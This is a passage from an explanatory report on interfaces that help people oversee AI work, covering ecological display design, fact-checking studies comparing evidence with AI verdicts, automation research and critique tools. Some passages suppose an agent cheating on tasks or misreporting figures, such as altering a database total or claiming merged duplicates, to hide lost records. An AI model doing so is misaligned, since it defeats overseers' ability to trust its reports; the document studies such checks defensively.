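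Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological interface design*, set two goals for a display. It should support all three kinds of behaviour, and it should not force people into a more demanding kind than the task requires. Each kind has its own design principle:

- **Skills:** people should be able to act directly on the display, for example by dragging a marker to open a valve.
- **Rules:** each constraint of the work should have its own consistent visual cue.
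- **Knowledge:** the display should lay out the work as an abstraction hierarchy, a map that connects its purposes to the means of achieving them, so that people don't have to carry the map in their heads.

The principle for rules is important when reviewing AI work because many cues that reviewers use, such as passing tests, are only loosely connected to success. A cue tied to the constraint itself, such as the number of records unaccounted for, does not have this weakness.

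### From a water tank to a database

Vicente and Rasmussen worked out the method on DURESS, a simulated plant in which two streams of water feed two tanks. The operator uses six valves, two pumps and two heaters to keep one tank at 40°C and the other at 20°C, while supplying as much water as outside demand requires. A conventional display shows the pipes and components with their readings. The ecological display adds the relations between the readings. For the water in a tank, the relation is:

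- Rate of change of volume = (mass flowing in − mass flowing out) / density of water

The display draws this as a funnel. The width of the top shows the inflow, the width of the bottom shows the outflow, and the slope of the line joining them shows how fast the water level should be changing. When inflow equals outflow, the line is vertical and the level should hold steady. If the level falls anyway, water must be leaving by a route the meters don't cover, such as a leak. Operators can see this even if they have never dealt with a leak and the designer never thought of one, because conservation of mass holds whatever has gone wrong. A relation that stays true through every change in the system is called an invariant.

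The abstraction hierarchy has five levels, each describing the whole system in different terms. The level above explains why something is there, and the level below explains how it works. The table gives the levels for DURESS and for a possible migration display.

| Level | DURESS | Database migration |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Supply enough water at the right temperature | Serve every customer from the new database once the old one is gone |
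| Abstract function | Conservation of mass and energy | Records in equal records out |
| Generalised function | Adding, heating, storing and removing water | Reading, converting, merging and writing records, with a count before and after each step |
| Physical function | Settings of the valves, pumps and heaters | Which date formats the script accepts, and what it does with the rest |
| Physical form | Appearance and position of the components | The individual records and where each is stored |

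A funnel would be a poor way to draw the record balance. On a display 1,000 pixels wide, the top edge would be 1,000 pixels and the bottom edge 996, and hardly anyone would notice the difference. A better display would show the remainder by itself, on a scale that starts at zero:

- Unaccounted records = records in the old database − records in the new one − duplicates merged

In the example, the gap is 10,000 − 9,960 − 0 = 40. Two ordinary database queries supply the totals, so the reviewer learns about the gap without a verdict from an assistant.

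The reviewer can then move down the hierarchy to find the cause. The counts for each step show 10,000 records entering the conversion and 9,960 leaving it. One level further down, the display shows that the script skips any record whose date it cannot read. The bottom level lists the 40 skipped records, all with dates in the old format. The reviewer can also use this list to rule out the possibility that the agent had removed duplicates.

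Vicente and Rasmussen describe the same kind of search in DURESS. If a tank's temperature drifts, the operator first checks whether the cause is the amount of water or the amount of energy. If it is the energy, the operator checks whether the input or the output has changed and, if it is the input, which of the two inputs is responsible. Each step rules out a large part of the plant.

The customer totals can match even when a migration has failed, for example if the script lost 40 customers and copied 40 others twice. The display should therefore match records by customer number, and perhaps compare the sum of all account balances before and after, in case the script altered the contents. DURESS similarly tracks energy as well as mass, because a tank can hold the right amount of water at the wrong temperature.

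The designer must also decide which stage of the work the display is for. Van Paassen and colleagues found that aircraft displays have to target a particular time span. A pilot avoiding a mountain needs to know how the aircraft will respond over the next few seconds, which is irrelevant to someone planning the whole flight. Likewise, the record balance means little while a migration is half finished. A display for approving an agent's individual commands might instead show what each command can change and whether anyone can undo it.

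Software that can calculate the gap can also block the deletion whenever the gap is not zero, and for a constraint this strict, a developer should probably make it do so. The display is more useful when a gap could be legitimate, such as when the company asked the agent to leave out closed accounts, or when someone has to find out what went wrong.

### What happened when operators used these displays

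The longest test lasted six months. *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* compared an ecological display with a conventional diagram of pipes and instruments, using a version of the simulation, DURESS II. Participants started up the plant, adjusted it, shut it down and dealt with both routine and non-routine faults. Overall, participants using the ecological display detected faults faster, diagnosed them more accurately and recovered from them faster. But individuals differed substantially, so the average result is a weak guide to how any one operator would do. The study's length is a strength, because an advantage that came only from the display's novelty would probably have faded.

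*Ecological interface design* (Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues, 2017) reviews several other experiments that compared ways of building an ecological display. In one, Ham and Yoon tested three ecological displays for the cooling system of a nuclear power plant. Operators did significantly better with a display that explicitly connected the plant's processes to the physical laws behind them. For the migration, the equivalent would be a display that connects the conversion step to the overall balance of records.

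Burns varied how closely a display brought related information together. People detected faults fastest with a display that integrated the information only a little, but they diagnosed faults fastest and most accurately with the most integrated display. Detection and diagnosis may therefore need different displays. A queue of AI work for review could show one number per job, such as the count of records unaccounted for, and open the full hierarchy only when the reviewer selects a job.

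Even a well-designed display can't make up for missing measurements. In a further experiment, Reising and Sanderson varied how many sensors fed the display. Participants diagnosed failures best with an ecological display and the fuller set of sensors.

### A test with faulty automated advice

Borst and colleagues ran an experiment that is closer to AI review than controlling a plant is, because participants checked a program's recommendations. The program suggested ways to keep aircraft apart or direct them to their exit points. Participants had 30 seconds to accept or reject each suggestion, and if they did nothing, the program would carry it out. The 16 participants were students and staff at Delft University of Technology, and none were professional air traffic controllers.

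When a participant selected an aircraft, the display showed which combinations of heading and speed were safe for it. Each nearby aircraft created a triangular forbidden zone, and any combination outside the triangles would keep the aircraft apart. The radar screen took aircraft positions from ground radar, but the triangles were based on positions the aircraft broadcast. In the fault scenarios, one aircraft broadcast a position 7.5 nautical miles behind its real one, which made three of the four recommendations wrong. An attentive participant could notice that one triangle didn't point at any aircraft on the radar screen.

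All participants used this display, so the experiment did not compare ecological and conventional designs. Half also had a feature that linked the levels of the hierarchy. Clicking a triangle highlighted its aircraft, and hovering over an aircraft highlighted its triangle.

The linked group diagnosed the fault more often in complex traffic, but the difference only just reached statistical significance, with eight people in each group. There was no significant difference in simple traffic. The links also did not clearly lead people to reject more of the wrong advice, which both groups often accepted. Three participants rejected all or nearly all of the wrong recommendations, while two accepted every one.

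This was partly because participants sometimes accepted advice without agreeing with it. They could steer an aircraft themselves only after the program had given advice about it. Ten of the 16 treated the advice mainly as a chance to take control, often accepting a recommendation and then changing the aircraft's course. The "accept" button was also above the "reject" button, which may have encouraged this. A developer who counts approvals to measure what reviewers believe about an AI's work could likewise mistake approval for agreement.

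Other participants noticed that something was wrong but misread it. They thought the faulty aircraft was to one side of its reported position, when it was ahead of that position. This made the advice seem only inefficient, so they accepted it, made a small correction, and had to intervene again later.

Borst and colleagues also point out that a display showing every safe option helps people judge a recommendation but gives them more reasons to prefer something else. In the scenarios without faults, participants gave about 55% more commands than necessary. People review an AI agent's work partly so that they can disagree with it, but redoing sound work slightly differently wastes the time the agent was supposed to save.

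### Interfaces for reviewing AI

In *Ironies of Generative AI*, Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024) proposed bringing the method to generative AI. They argue that generative AI shifts people from producing work to evaluating it, much as earlier automation turned pilots and plant operators into supervisors, and that remedies from those fields should carry over. A coding assistant could show how its suggestion would affect the whole program, not just the lines around the new code. It could also present the suggestion at several levels, from an outline in plain steps down to the finished code. The argument rests on analogy, and the paper reports no experiment with such a display. Its main concern is lost productivity, not missed errors.

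Simkute and colleagues also depart from the original method by recommending that AI systems match users' mental models, preferences and expectations. For Vicente and Rasmussen, the hierarchy describes how the system works and therefore how operators should think about it, whatever they currently believe. This matters for oversight because if developers trust passing tests too much, a display built around their expectations would put the test results at the top and reinforce that mistake.

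Ecological interface design differs in the same way from interviewing reviewers about what they need. Interviews can reveal the cues that good reviewers use, but analyzing the work can reveal a constraint that none of them checks. Van Paassen and colleagues argue that starting from the work makes radically new designs possible, while starting from users or their current tasks tends to produce gradual improvements.

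Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, already lets users explore what agents have done. An AI assistant reads a collection of agent transcripts, which can run to 400 million tokens, or very roughly ten years of full-time reading for one person. The user starts with a broad worry, such as whether an agent is cheating on its tasks. The assistant shows examples and asks follow-up questions until the worry is a precise question, then answers it with evidence from the transcripts.

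Docent is a great help to someone with too much to read, but a transcript mainly shows what the agent did, not the requirements its work had to satisfy. The transcript of the migration would contain the script, with its instruction to skip unreadable dates, but might not include the number of records skipped. A user who asked about skipped data would probably find the instruction, but one who asked whether the agent had completed every step of its plan might not. A good test of Docent as an oversight aid would be whether people answer factual questions about the agents' behaviour more accurately after using it.

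### Better work for reviewers, with no count of errors

Two recent studies designed interfaces for people who oversee AI, but they aimed to improve the reviewers' experience of the work. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops with four groups of three people from psychology and computer science. Participants first checked an AI's grading of 82 exam and exercise answers in 20 minutes, or under 15 seconds each. They then discussed what would have helped and built paper models of better interfaces.

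Many participants had tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred more selective approaches, such as looking for undeserved points in areas where they thought the AI was weak, or concentrating on borderline grades. They wanted to have a clear role, see how the AI reached its decisions, contribute meaningfully to the task, and interact with other reviewers and with the AI. Faas and colleagues derived twelve considerations for designers from these requests and from research on job design. Nobody used the paper models to review real grading, so the study can't show whether they would help people find wrong grades.

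*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* put some of these ideas into practice. For three months, eight tutors on a university statistics course reviewed conversations between students and an AI learning assistant, at least five each per week. The tutors found the work repetitive and doubted that their feedback had any effect. In the ninth week, the researchers introduced six changes:

- a filter for choosing which conversations to review
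- a way to save conversations for later
- comments on the tutors' own feedback
- a page for sharing interesting cases with other tutors
- messages to students
- a revision of the AI's instructions based on the tutors' feedback so far

The tutors particularly liked the filter and the sharing page. All but one rated their sense of mastery higher after the changes, and the other gave the same rating as before. But they still weren't sure that their reviews mattered, since their feedback had changed the assistant only once. They had the new interface for only about three weeks, and eight people are too few for a statistical test.

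The study did not measure whether tutors caught more of the AI's mistakes. More satisfying work might help, since a bored reviewer pays less attention. But the filter could also draw tutors away from errors, because they used it to find the conversations they thought most stimulating, which are not necessarily the ones with mistakes. To learn whether such a filter improves oversight, a developer would have to plant mistakes in both interesting and dull conversations.

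The evidence that ecological displays help people find faults comes from industrial plants and aircraft, while the studies of interfaces for AI oversight concern motivation and satisfaction. An experiment that gives reviewers a display of the constraints the AI's work must satisfy, and counts the errors they catch, would test whether these displays also help people oversee AI. The migration would make a good first case because it is easy to establish what the correct result is.

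### When the work has no conservation law

Much of what AI systems produce, such as essays, research plans and hints to students, has no equation like a balance of records to specify what it must contain. The method might therefore seem to work only for tasks that are already easy to check.

A display can show constraints that people set as well as laws of nature. Vicente and Rasmussen include the purposes of a system and the limits set by its design. The forbidden zones in the air traffic display depend on a rule that aircraft at the same altitude must stay five nautical miles apart. AI work often has comparable rules. Every quotation in a research summary must appear in its source, the lines of a budget must add up to the total, and a small code fix should not alter unrelated files. A display could, for example, list the quotations that match no source, without judging the summary as a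 whole.

Such rules cover only part of what makes work good. A summary can quote every source accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion, and a reviewer may be less inclined to read it when the display shows that it meets every constraint.

People may also disagree about what the rules should be. The tutors had no shared standard for the learning assistant, and one noticed that they had treated a behaviour as a problem in one conversation and its opposite as a problem in another. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* argues that an interface can show reviewers where their judgements differ and help them discuss it, but someone responsible for the system has to set the standard.

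Even a good analysis can leave something out. Vicente and Rasmussen concede that operators have to "trust the designer", because a display can show only the properties its designer chose to include. If a shoelace snaps, its tension matters, but none of the 15 dials measures tension. They argue that the laws of physics and the plant's original design still limit what can happen, and that the hierarchy includes both. This argument is more convincing for a power plant than for software. A script could garble every accented letter in customers' names and leave the number of records, the customer numbers and the account balances intact, so a display of those three properties would not reveal the error.

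### When the numbers come from the agent

A display can also be wrong because its data are wrong. Suppose the migration display took its figures from the agent's log, and the log counted only the records the script had converted. The display would show 9,960 records in and 9,960 out, and this visual balance might reassure the reviewer more than the log alone would.

Designers of ecological displays have worried since the early days that operators would go on trusting a display after a sensor had failed. Borst and colleagues cite several experiments in which people with ecological displays diagnosed such failures better than people with conventional ones. They conclude that ecological displays are not inherently vulnerable to bad data, but that much depends on how completely they represent the system. In their own experiment, participants had a chance of spotting the false position because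 the radar did not depend on the aircraft's broadcasts, but the mismatch was too small to see when the other aircraft was more than about 50 nautical miles away.

For the migration, the display should therefore query both databases itself. It should also record the old total before the agent starts, because an agent with permission to change the old database could alter that total. If the display accepts the agent's report that it merged 40 duplicates, it will show no gap between the totals, even if those records were lost. A safer design would require the agent to name the surviving record for each duplicate, so that a query could confirm that both belonged to the same customer.

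Independent measurements are not always available. If an agent recommends a supplier after reading 50 web pages, a display can show which pages it opened, but there is no independent record of how it weighed them. The reviewer can still check the supplier's own terms to see whether the recommendation meets constraints such as price and delivery date.

### The cost of the analysis

Someone has to work out the hierarchy before anyone can draw the display. Vicente and Rasmussen say each field of work makes its own demands and needs its own detailed design, so their principles are not a cookbook. A developer whose agent handles a hundred kinds of task can't commission a hundred such analyses, whereas a general AI reviewer could start reviewing all hundred kinds at once.

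The effort of building the hierarchy is easier to justify when a company can use it for many jobs. Borst and colleagues explain that the hierarchy describes the work independently of any particular procedure and of whether a person or a machine does it. An analysis of database migrations would therefore still apply after the company replaced its agent with a newer model, while a study of the old agent's typical mistakes might not. A language model could perhaps draft the hierarchy, but an expert would have to check it, because any constraint missing from the hierarchy would also be missing from every later review.

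Reviewers also need training. The participants in the air traffic experiment already knew the display from earlier studies or courses and still did ten practice runs. DURESS was meant to represent plants whose operators are rigorously trained and use the same interface every day. Someone who reviews a migration in the morning and a marketing plan in the afternoon would get less from a specialised display for either.

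The full method therefore suits work that is frequent, consequential and measurable, such as payments or changes to a company's servers. For a single database migration, an engineer could skip most of the analysis and add one line to the approval screen showing how many old records have no counterpart in the new database.

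## Giving reviewers evidence or giving them a verdict

The engineer can get evidence, such as a count of unmatched records on the approval screen, or a verdict, such as an assistant's report that the migration is incomplete. Jain and colleagues made the most direct comparison of these two kinds of help in several rounds of fact-checking experiments.

### A fact-checker that quotes its sources

Reviewers in these experiments judged whether individual sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from its answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. In a typical case, someone asks why some lakes are green, and the reviewer checks the claim in Gemini's answer that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilizers for algae. Three trained fact-checkers had rated each sentence, and their majority rating served as ground truth.

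The researchers trained Gemini 1.5 Pro to check a sentence in five steps:

1. Split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. Search the web for evidence for and against each claim.
3. Select the most relevant quotations from the search results.
4. Explain whether the evidence supports each claim.
5. Rate each claim, and rate the sentence accurate only if every claim is.

A separate program discarded any output whose quotations did not match the search results word for word. Reviewers could therefore trust that the quotations were genuine, but not that the websites were right or that the quotations had been selected fairly.

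To measure confidence, the researchers ran the model 50 times on each sentence. About 33 of the 50 outputs passed the format check on average, and the AI's rating was whichever one most of them gave:

- Confidence = outputs that agree with the majority rating / all outputs that passed the check

If the model rates a sentence accurate in 20 of 33 outputs, the AI's answer is "accurate" with 61% confidence. Confidence cannot fall below 50%, because the model only ever gave one of two ratings.

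### Sending the uncertain sentences to people

The AI alone was right on 87.7% of the sentences. In the first round, 475 paid online reviewers rated all the sentences without the assistant, though they could search the web. Individual reviewers were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote was right on 80.6% of the sentences (the paper's appendix gives 84.7%).

People did worse overall but better on the sentences the AI was unsure about. Jain and colleagues therefore kept the AI's rating when its confidence was above 62% and used the reviewers' majority vote otherwise. This sent 280 sentences to people, who were right on 71.3% of them, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. The size of the gain follows from simple arithmetic:

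- Gain from routing = share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy on those cases − the AI's accuracy on them)

A 10.8-point difference on 280 of the 1,918 cases gives a gain of 1.6 points across all cases. Routing can work even when the AI is better overall, because people need to outperform it only on the cases they receive.

The same rule also means that reviewers never see most of the AI's errors. The AI got about 236 sentences wrong, but it was confident about roughly 125 of those, so no reviewer checked them. Even if reviewers had made no mistakes on the 280 sentences they did check, overall accuracy would have risen only to 93.5%.

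The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they measured the result on, which tends to make the result look better than it is. However, a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone, and 62% worked again when the researchers later collected new ratings of the same sentences. A company could set its threshold more carefully with the approach in *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026), which uses experts' evaluations of AI outputs to automate as much work as possible while limiting the error rate among unreviewed answers.

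A bigger problem is that an AI can be confident when it is wrong, which also limited routing in the study by Shi and colleagues. On the three deception datasets that Xu and colleagues used, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, paired 23 expert players with 16 AI agents in a question-answering game. When the person and the AI disagreed, which is the only time a router's choice matters, the agents' reported confidence was again close to chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

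### Evidence without the conclusion

The second round tested which parts of the AI's output helped people with the uncertain sentences. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, rated sentences on which the AI's confidence was 75% or lower. One group worked unaided, and each of the other nine saw a different selection from the output. The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 sentences that the routing rule sends to people.

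| What reviewers saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the assistant | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row. One figure caption in the paper gives unaided accuracy as 69.3%, but the appendix's 67.3% is the number that fits the breakdown.)

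Reviewers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did best when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they did far worse than people working alone, with a correction rate about 16 points lower. Reviewers who saw only the evidence gained less when the AI was right, but their correction rate did not fall.

The other groups help show which parts of the output mattered. Search results without the selected quotations made no detectable difference, so selecting the quotations was evidently useful. A verdict alone on the sentence helped when it was right and did no statistically clear harm when it was wrong. When a wrong verdict came with a confidence score, the harm was statistically clear. Accuracy was lowest, at 64.9%, when reviewers saw two full outputs arguing for opposite ratings, a simple form of debate.

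The improvement from 67.3% to 73.3% (p = 0.023) is weaker support for showing evidence alone than it may seem, because it was one of nine comparisons with the same unaided group. If none of the nine kinds of help had any effect, and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 19% chance of at least one result this strong. The group that saw only the evidence was also not significantly more accurate overall than the group that saw the reasoning and verdicts as well. The harm from the fuller output when the AI was wrong is much better established, with a p-value below 0.001, which is low enough to survive a correction for nine comparisons.

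Jain and colleagues also point out that an AI can reach a wrong verdict from sound evidence. It might find the right web page and misread it. A reviewer who sees the quotation without the verdict then has a good chance of reading it correctly.

### How much the evidence added

The paper's best result, 91.3% accuracy, came from sending the uncertain sentences to reviewers who had the evidence. This required more ratings per sentence than the second round had produced, so the researchers reran the evidence condition with 264 people, and anyone from the earlier rounds could take part again. Individual reviewers were right on 75.1% of the 280 sentences, and their majority vote was right on 84.5%.

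Jain and colleagues compare this with a figure of 89.3%, which is based on unaided ratings from the first round, when the task was new. The two groups therefore differed in experience as well as in what they saw. Experience alone may account for much of the difference, because unaided reviewers in the third round, who had more practice, were individually right on 74.1% of the same sentences, one point below the group with the evidence.

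The third round is a fairer test because all its groups worked during the same period and came from the same experienced pool. The table shows accuracy over all 1,918 sentences.

| Who judged the uncertain sentences in the third round | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| The AI | 87.7% |
| Unaided reviewers | 90.3% |
| Reviewers with search results and quotations | 90.5% |
| Reviewers with reasoning and verdicts as well | 89.3% |
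| Reviewers with reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

Sending uncertain sentences to practised people was worth 2.6 points. Giving those people evidence was worth another 0.2 points, or about four sentences, which is well within chance. The full output with confidence scores did real harm, lowering individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. (This round had fewer ratings per sentence than the earlier ones, so its majority votes are comparable with each other but not with the 91.3%.)

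Reviewers may have stopped benefiting from the evidence because they had learned to find it themselves. The assistant saved them from searching the web, which they could always do on their own and which gets easier with practice. If so, finding evidence held reviewers back only while they were inexperienced. But the researchers did not study how people searched, and there are other explanations. People could join several groups in the third round, so some of the unaided reviewers had probably used the assistant before and learned from it. Those who kept coming back may also have been better at the task from the start.

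A side experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers offered some reviewers double pay for getting at least 80% of their ratings right. In these groups, reviewers who saw the evidence scored 72.4% and unaided reviewers scored 68.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Even with the bonus, reviewers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did much worse than unaided reviewers when the AI was wrong.

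In the 2026 follow-up studies, Shi and colleagues call giving evidence alone a promising starting point, but neither they nor Xu and colleagues tested whether it helps. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), another online fact-checking experiment, is the nearest independent test. The best policy in that experiment was to automate the cases on which the AI was confident and leave the rest to people. Also giving people the AI's predictions improved results negligibly. This closely matches the third round, in which routing produced nearly all of the gain.

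The two experiments support different conclusions about what to show people. Under the best policy Agarwal and colleagues found, people see the AI's prediction in full. Their participants gave the predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. Wrong predictions do less harm when people tend to discount them, so a designer needs to know whether their own reviewers give predictions too little weight or too much.

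Experts can also misuse AI predictions. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information did. The radiologists underweighted the predictions and treated them as independent of what they already knew. The result supports giving people information, but the information that helped was context the AI lacked rather than evidence it had selected.

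### Reading the sources or reading the explanation

A smaller experiment held the evidence constant and varied who drew the conclusion. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people, in five groups of 16, to judge claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. One group saw only the claims. Another also read ten passages from Wikipedia. A third instead read a short explanation and verdict that ChatGPT had written from the same passages.

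| What people saw | Explanation right | Explanation wrong | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% | 59% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% | 73% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 74% |

Average accuracy was almost the same with the passages as with the explanation, but people who read a wrong explanation did worse than chance. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they don't seem to have become suspicious. Those who caught a wrong explanation most often did so by noticing that it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT rejected the claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then gave details showing that it was true.

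The benefit of evidence looks larger here than in the experiments by Jain and colleagues, partly because the unaided group was given only the claim. The passages contained every sentence needed to check the claim in only 81.5% of cases, and people were less accurate in the others.

Evidence took much longer to read. People spent 2.53 minutes per claim with the passages and 1.01 minutes with the explanation, which works out to about 24 and 59 claims an hour. For a reviewer with a long queue, this difference in speed could matter more than a few points of accuracy. Jain and colleagues also found that search results and quotations slowed people down more than some other kinds of help.

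ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims, and a current model would probably do much better. That would raise the average accuracy of people who read its explanations, but it would not necessarily make them better at spotting wrong explanations.

### Evidence that lets a person check the answer

Some explanations do help people catch errors. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. An accurate account of how the AI reached its answer doesn't do this, because a system can reach a wrong answer through plausible reasoning.

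Their main example is an AI that classifies a maze as solvable and highlights a path through it. Finding a path may take a long time, but anyone can follow the highlighted one and see whether it crosses a wall. The person can then accept good answers quickly and spend their effort on the mazes where the AI failed. By contrast, suppose an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the phrases that influenced it most. Those phrases may well be positive even though the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible, so checking the answer means reading the whole review, which the person would have had to do anyway.

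Fok and Weld classified 29 results from earlier studies. In the five where the explanation allowed people to verify the answer, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened without the explanation, when people saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known, which makes it easier to fit the theory to the data.

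Evidence often lets a reviewer confirm one answer but not the opposite one. A legal path proves that the maze has a solution, but an illegal path doesn't prove that it has none. The same is true of the database migration. If an assistant lists 40 customer numbers that are missing from the new database, the engineer can look up a few and confirm the problem within a minute. An empty list doesn't show that every customer was copied unless the engineer trusts the query that produced it. To support an approval, the assistant would have to show the query and the two totals as well.

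A reviewer also needs enough knowledge to recognise a correct answer. A quotation from a medical journal doesn't much help a reviewer who cannot tell whether it supports the claim.

The fact-checking results suggest that giving reviewers evidence they can check is not enough. The reviewers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts also saw the quotations, so they could have checked the claims just as well as the group that saw only the quotations, but they were right far less often when the AI was wrong. Si and colleagues found a similar pattern. When the explanation was wrong, the group that saw it alongside the passages scored 43%, compared with 54% for the group that saw only the passages, though with 16 people in each group this difference could be chance. A conclusion can apparently lead people to use the evidence beside it less.

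### What older automation experiments found

Researchers who study aircraft and control rooms have compared these two kinds of help for decades. A meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in which people worked with different degrees of automation. It used the four classes of function proposed by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, and counted a system as more automated if it took over later functions or did more of the work within one. On that scale, quoted evidence helps reviewers acquire information, reasoning helps them analyse it, and a verdict helps them make the decision.

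Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation was associated with better performance while the automation worked and worse performance when it failed. The average rank correlations were +0.51 and −0.34, on a scale where −1 would mean that every increase in automation made performance worse. Six experiments compared systems that only supplied or analysed information with systems that also selected an action, and their correlations were stronger, at +0.68 and −0.90. They therefore suggest keeping people involved in decisions wherever a failure would be serious.

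At least two of those six experiments did not measure performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 comes from very few studies. The analysis also ranked systems by whether their differences were statistically significant, so it cannot show how much people's performance fell. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex real work.

The failures differ too. In the meta-analysis, a breakdown meant the automation stopped and people had to do the job by hand, whereas an assistant that gives a wrong verdict keeps running and looks the same as when it is right. The closest comparable result is on situation awareness (how well people understood what was going on), where some studies counted cases in which people followed wrong advice. Situation awareness also fell as automation increased, though less consistently (correlation −0.29).

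### When a verdict is the better help

The choice depends mostly on how often the AI is right about the cases people see. If *a* is that share, the second-round results give:

- Accuracy with evidence = 79.3% × a + 64% × (1 − a)
- Accuracy with evidence, reasoning and verdicts = 86% × a + 45% × (1 − a)

Evidence alone is better when the AI is right less than about 74% of the time, and adding the reasoning and verdicts is better above that. The AI was right on only 60.5% of the uncertain sentences, so it makes sense that evidence alone did better there. The same calculation for the experiment by Si and colleagues gives a threshold of about 70%.

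But the AI alone overtakes the reviewers soon afterwards, at about 76% accuracy in the first experiment and 73% in the second. There is only a narrow range in which a person who sees the AI's verdict does better than both a person with only the evidence and the AI alone. The calculation assumes that people's responses to right and wrong verdicts don't change with the AI's accuracy. This is unlikely to be exactly true, but the third round fits the calculation fairly well. When the AI was more confident, some of the fuller outputs helped people more than evidence did, but the AI alone did better still.

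A verdict is therefore most useful when a person has to make the decision, for instance because the law requires it, and the AI is usually right. Following the AI is then sensible even though the AI will sometimes be wrong. Fok and Weld use the example of a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and follows the AI in a rare case where it is wrong, this is over-reliance by the usual definition. Fok and Weld prefer to judge reliance by whether the person or the AI was more likely to be right when the person decided.

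Reviewers also have more to gain from a verdict when they are unsure and the AI is confident. *Why not both?* (2023) found that most of the benefit of a model's assistance came in those cases. An assistant could therefore ask reviewers how confident they are and offer a verdict only to those who are unsure. A verdict may also be the only practical help when the evidence would take too long to read or the reviewer could not interpret it.

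Even an accurate verdict can fail to help reviewers. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), a language model correctly identified 90% of false political headlines, but seeing its fact-checks did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, while seeing fact-checks written by people did. A developer who plans to show reviewers a verdict therefore has to test whether it makes them more accurate, since the assistant's accuracy is a poor predictor of how accurate they will be.

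## Critiques, debates and smaller subtasks

An assistant can also offer something between raw evidence and a verdict, and each way of doing this rests on an assumption about why reviewers fail. A critique that points out possible flaws in the AI's work should help someone who would recognise a flaw but can't find it. A debate between two models over whether the work is right should help someone who can compare two arguments but couldn't have come up with them. Having a model divide the work into smaller pieces for the reviewer to check should help someone who can't hold the whole of it in mind.

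### A critic for blood-bank technologists

Some of the evidence for critiques is older than language models. Blood-bank technologists identify the antibodies in a patient's blood by testing it against cells that carry known antigens, the molecules that antibodies react to. If a cell carries an antigen and doesn't react, the technologist can usually rule out the matching antibody. But a cell that carries two versions of the antigen may not react even when the antibody is present, so it is risky to rule out the antibody using that cell.

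A group at Ohio State University studied how experts solved such cases and what students got wrong. Miller, Smith and colleagues (1993) reported in *The use of computers in teaching clinical laboratory science* that textbooks left out much of what the group learned. The group used its findings to build a tutoring program. Students marked each antibody on the screen as ruled out, unlikely, possible, likely or confirmed, and the program compared these marks with a model of expert reasoning. When a student ruled out an antibody using the wrong kind of cell, an explanation appeared immediately. The program also flagged a final answer if the antibody was rare in such patients or would seldom produce the results on the screen. Students could request the program's interpretation of a set of results, but a message told them to try first, and the program then marked only the antibodies they had not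 judged correctly.

Guerlain, Smith and colleagues also built a critiquing program for qualified technologists. In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (1995), they compared technologists who used it with others who had no computer help. Those with the program misdiagnosed significantly fewer of the four cases (p < 0.000005).

*Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 2020, an online reissue of work from the 1990s) describes a pilot study that compared two roles for the computer with 32 certified technologists. In one role, the computer completed subtasks when the technologist asked. In the other, the technologist did the analysis and the computer criticised it along the way. Technologists made 29% more errors when the computer completed subtasks for them. That figure is not a comparison with unaided work, but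 it is an early warning about assistants that fill in part of the answer.

These programs criticised the person's reasoning, whereas the critics that AI developers have built since mostly criticise the AI's output. In the database migration, a critic of the older kind would watch what the reviewer checked. If the reviewer started opening records in the new database, the critic would point out that missing customers can't show up there. This could address the most common failure in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, where people ran extra checks that could not expose the defect. But such a critic needs a model of how a good reviewer checks the work. The Ohio State group had one for antibodies after years of study, but few developers have one for reviewing AI.

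### Finding flaws in summaries

OpenAI started by training language models to critique summaries. According to *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), the approach depends on critiques being easier to judge than the work itself. For instance, confirming a bug that someone has pointed out is easier than finding it.

In one experiment, reviewers were asked to list as many flaws as they could in summaries of stories and articles. Some summaries came from a model, some from people, and some from people who had deliberately hidden a flaw in them. Half the time, reviewers also saw up to eight critiques from the model and could adopt any of them with a click.

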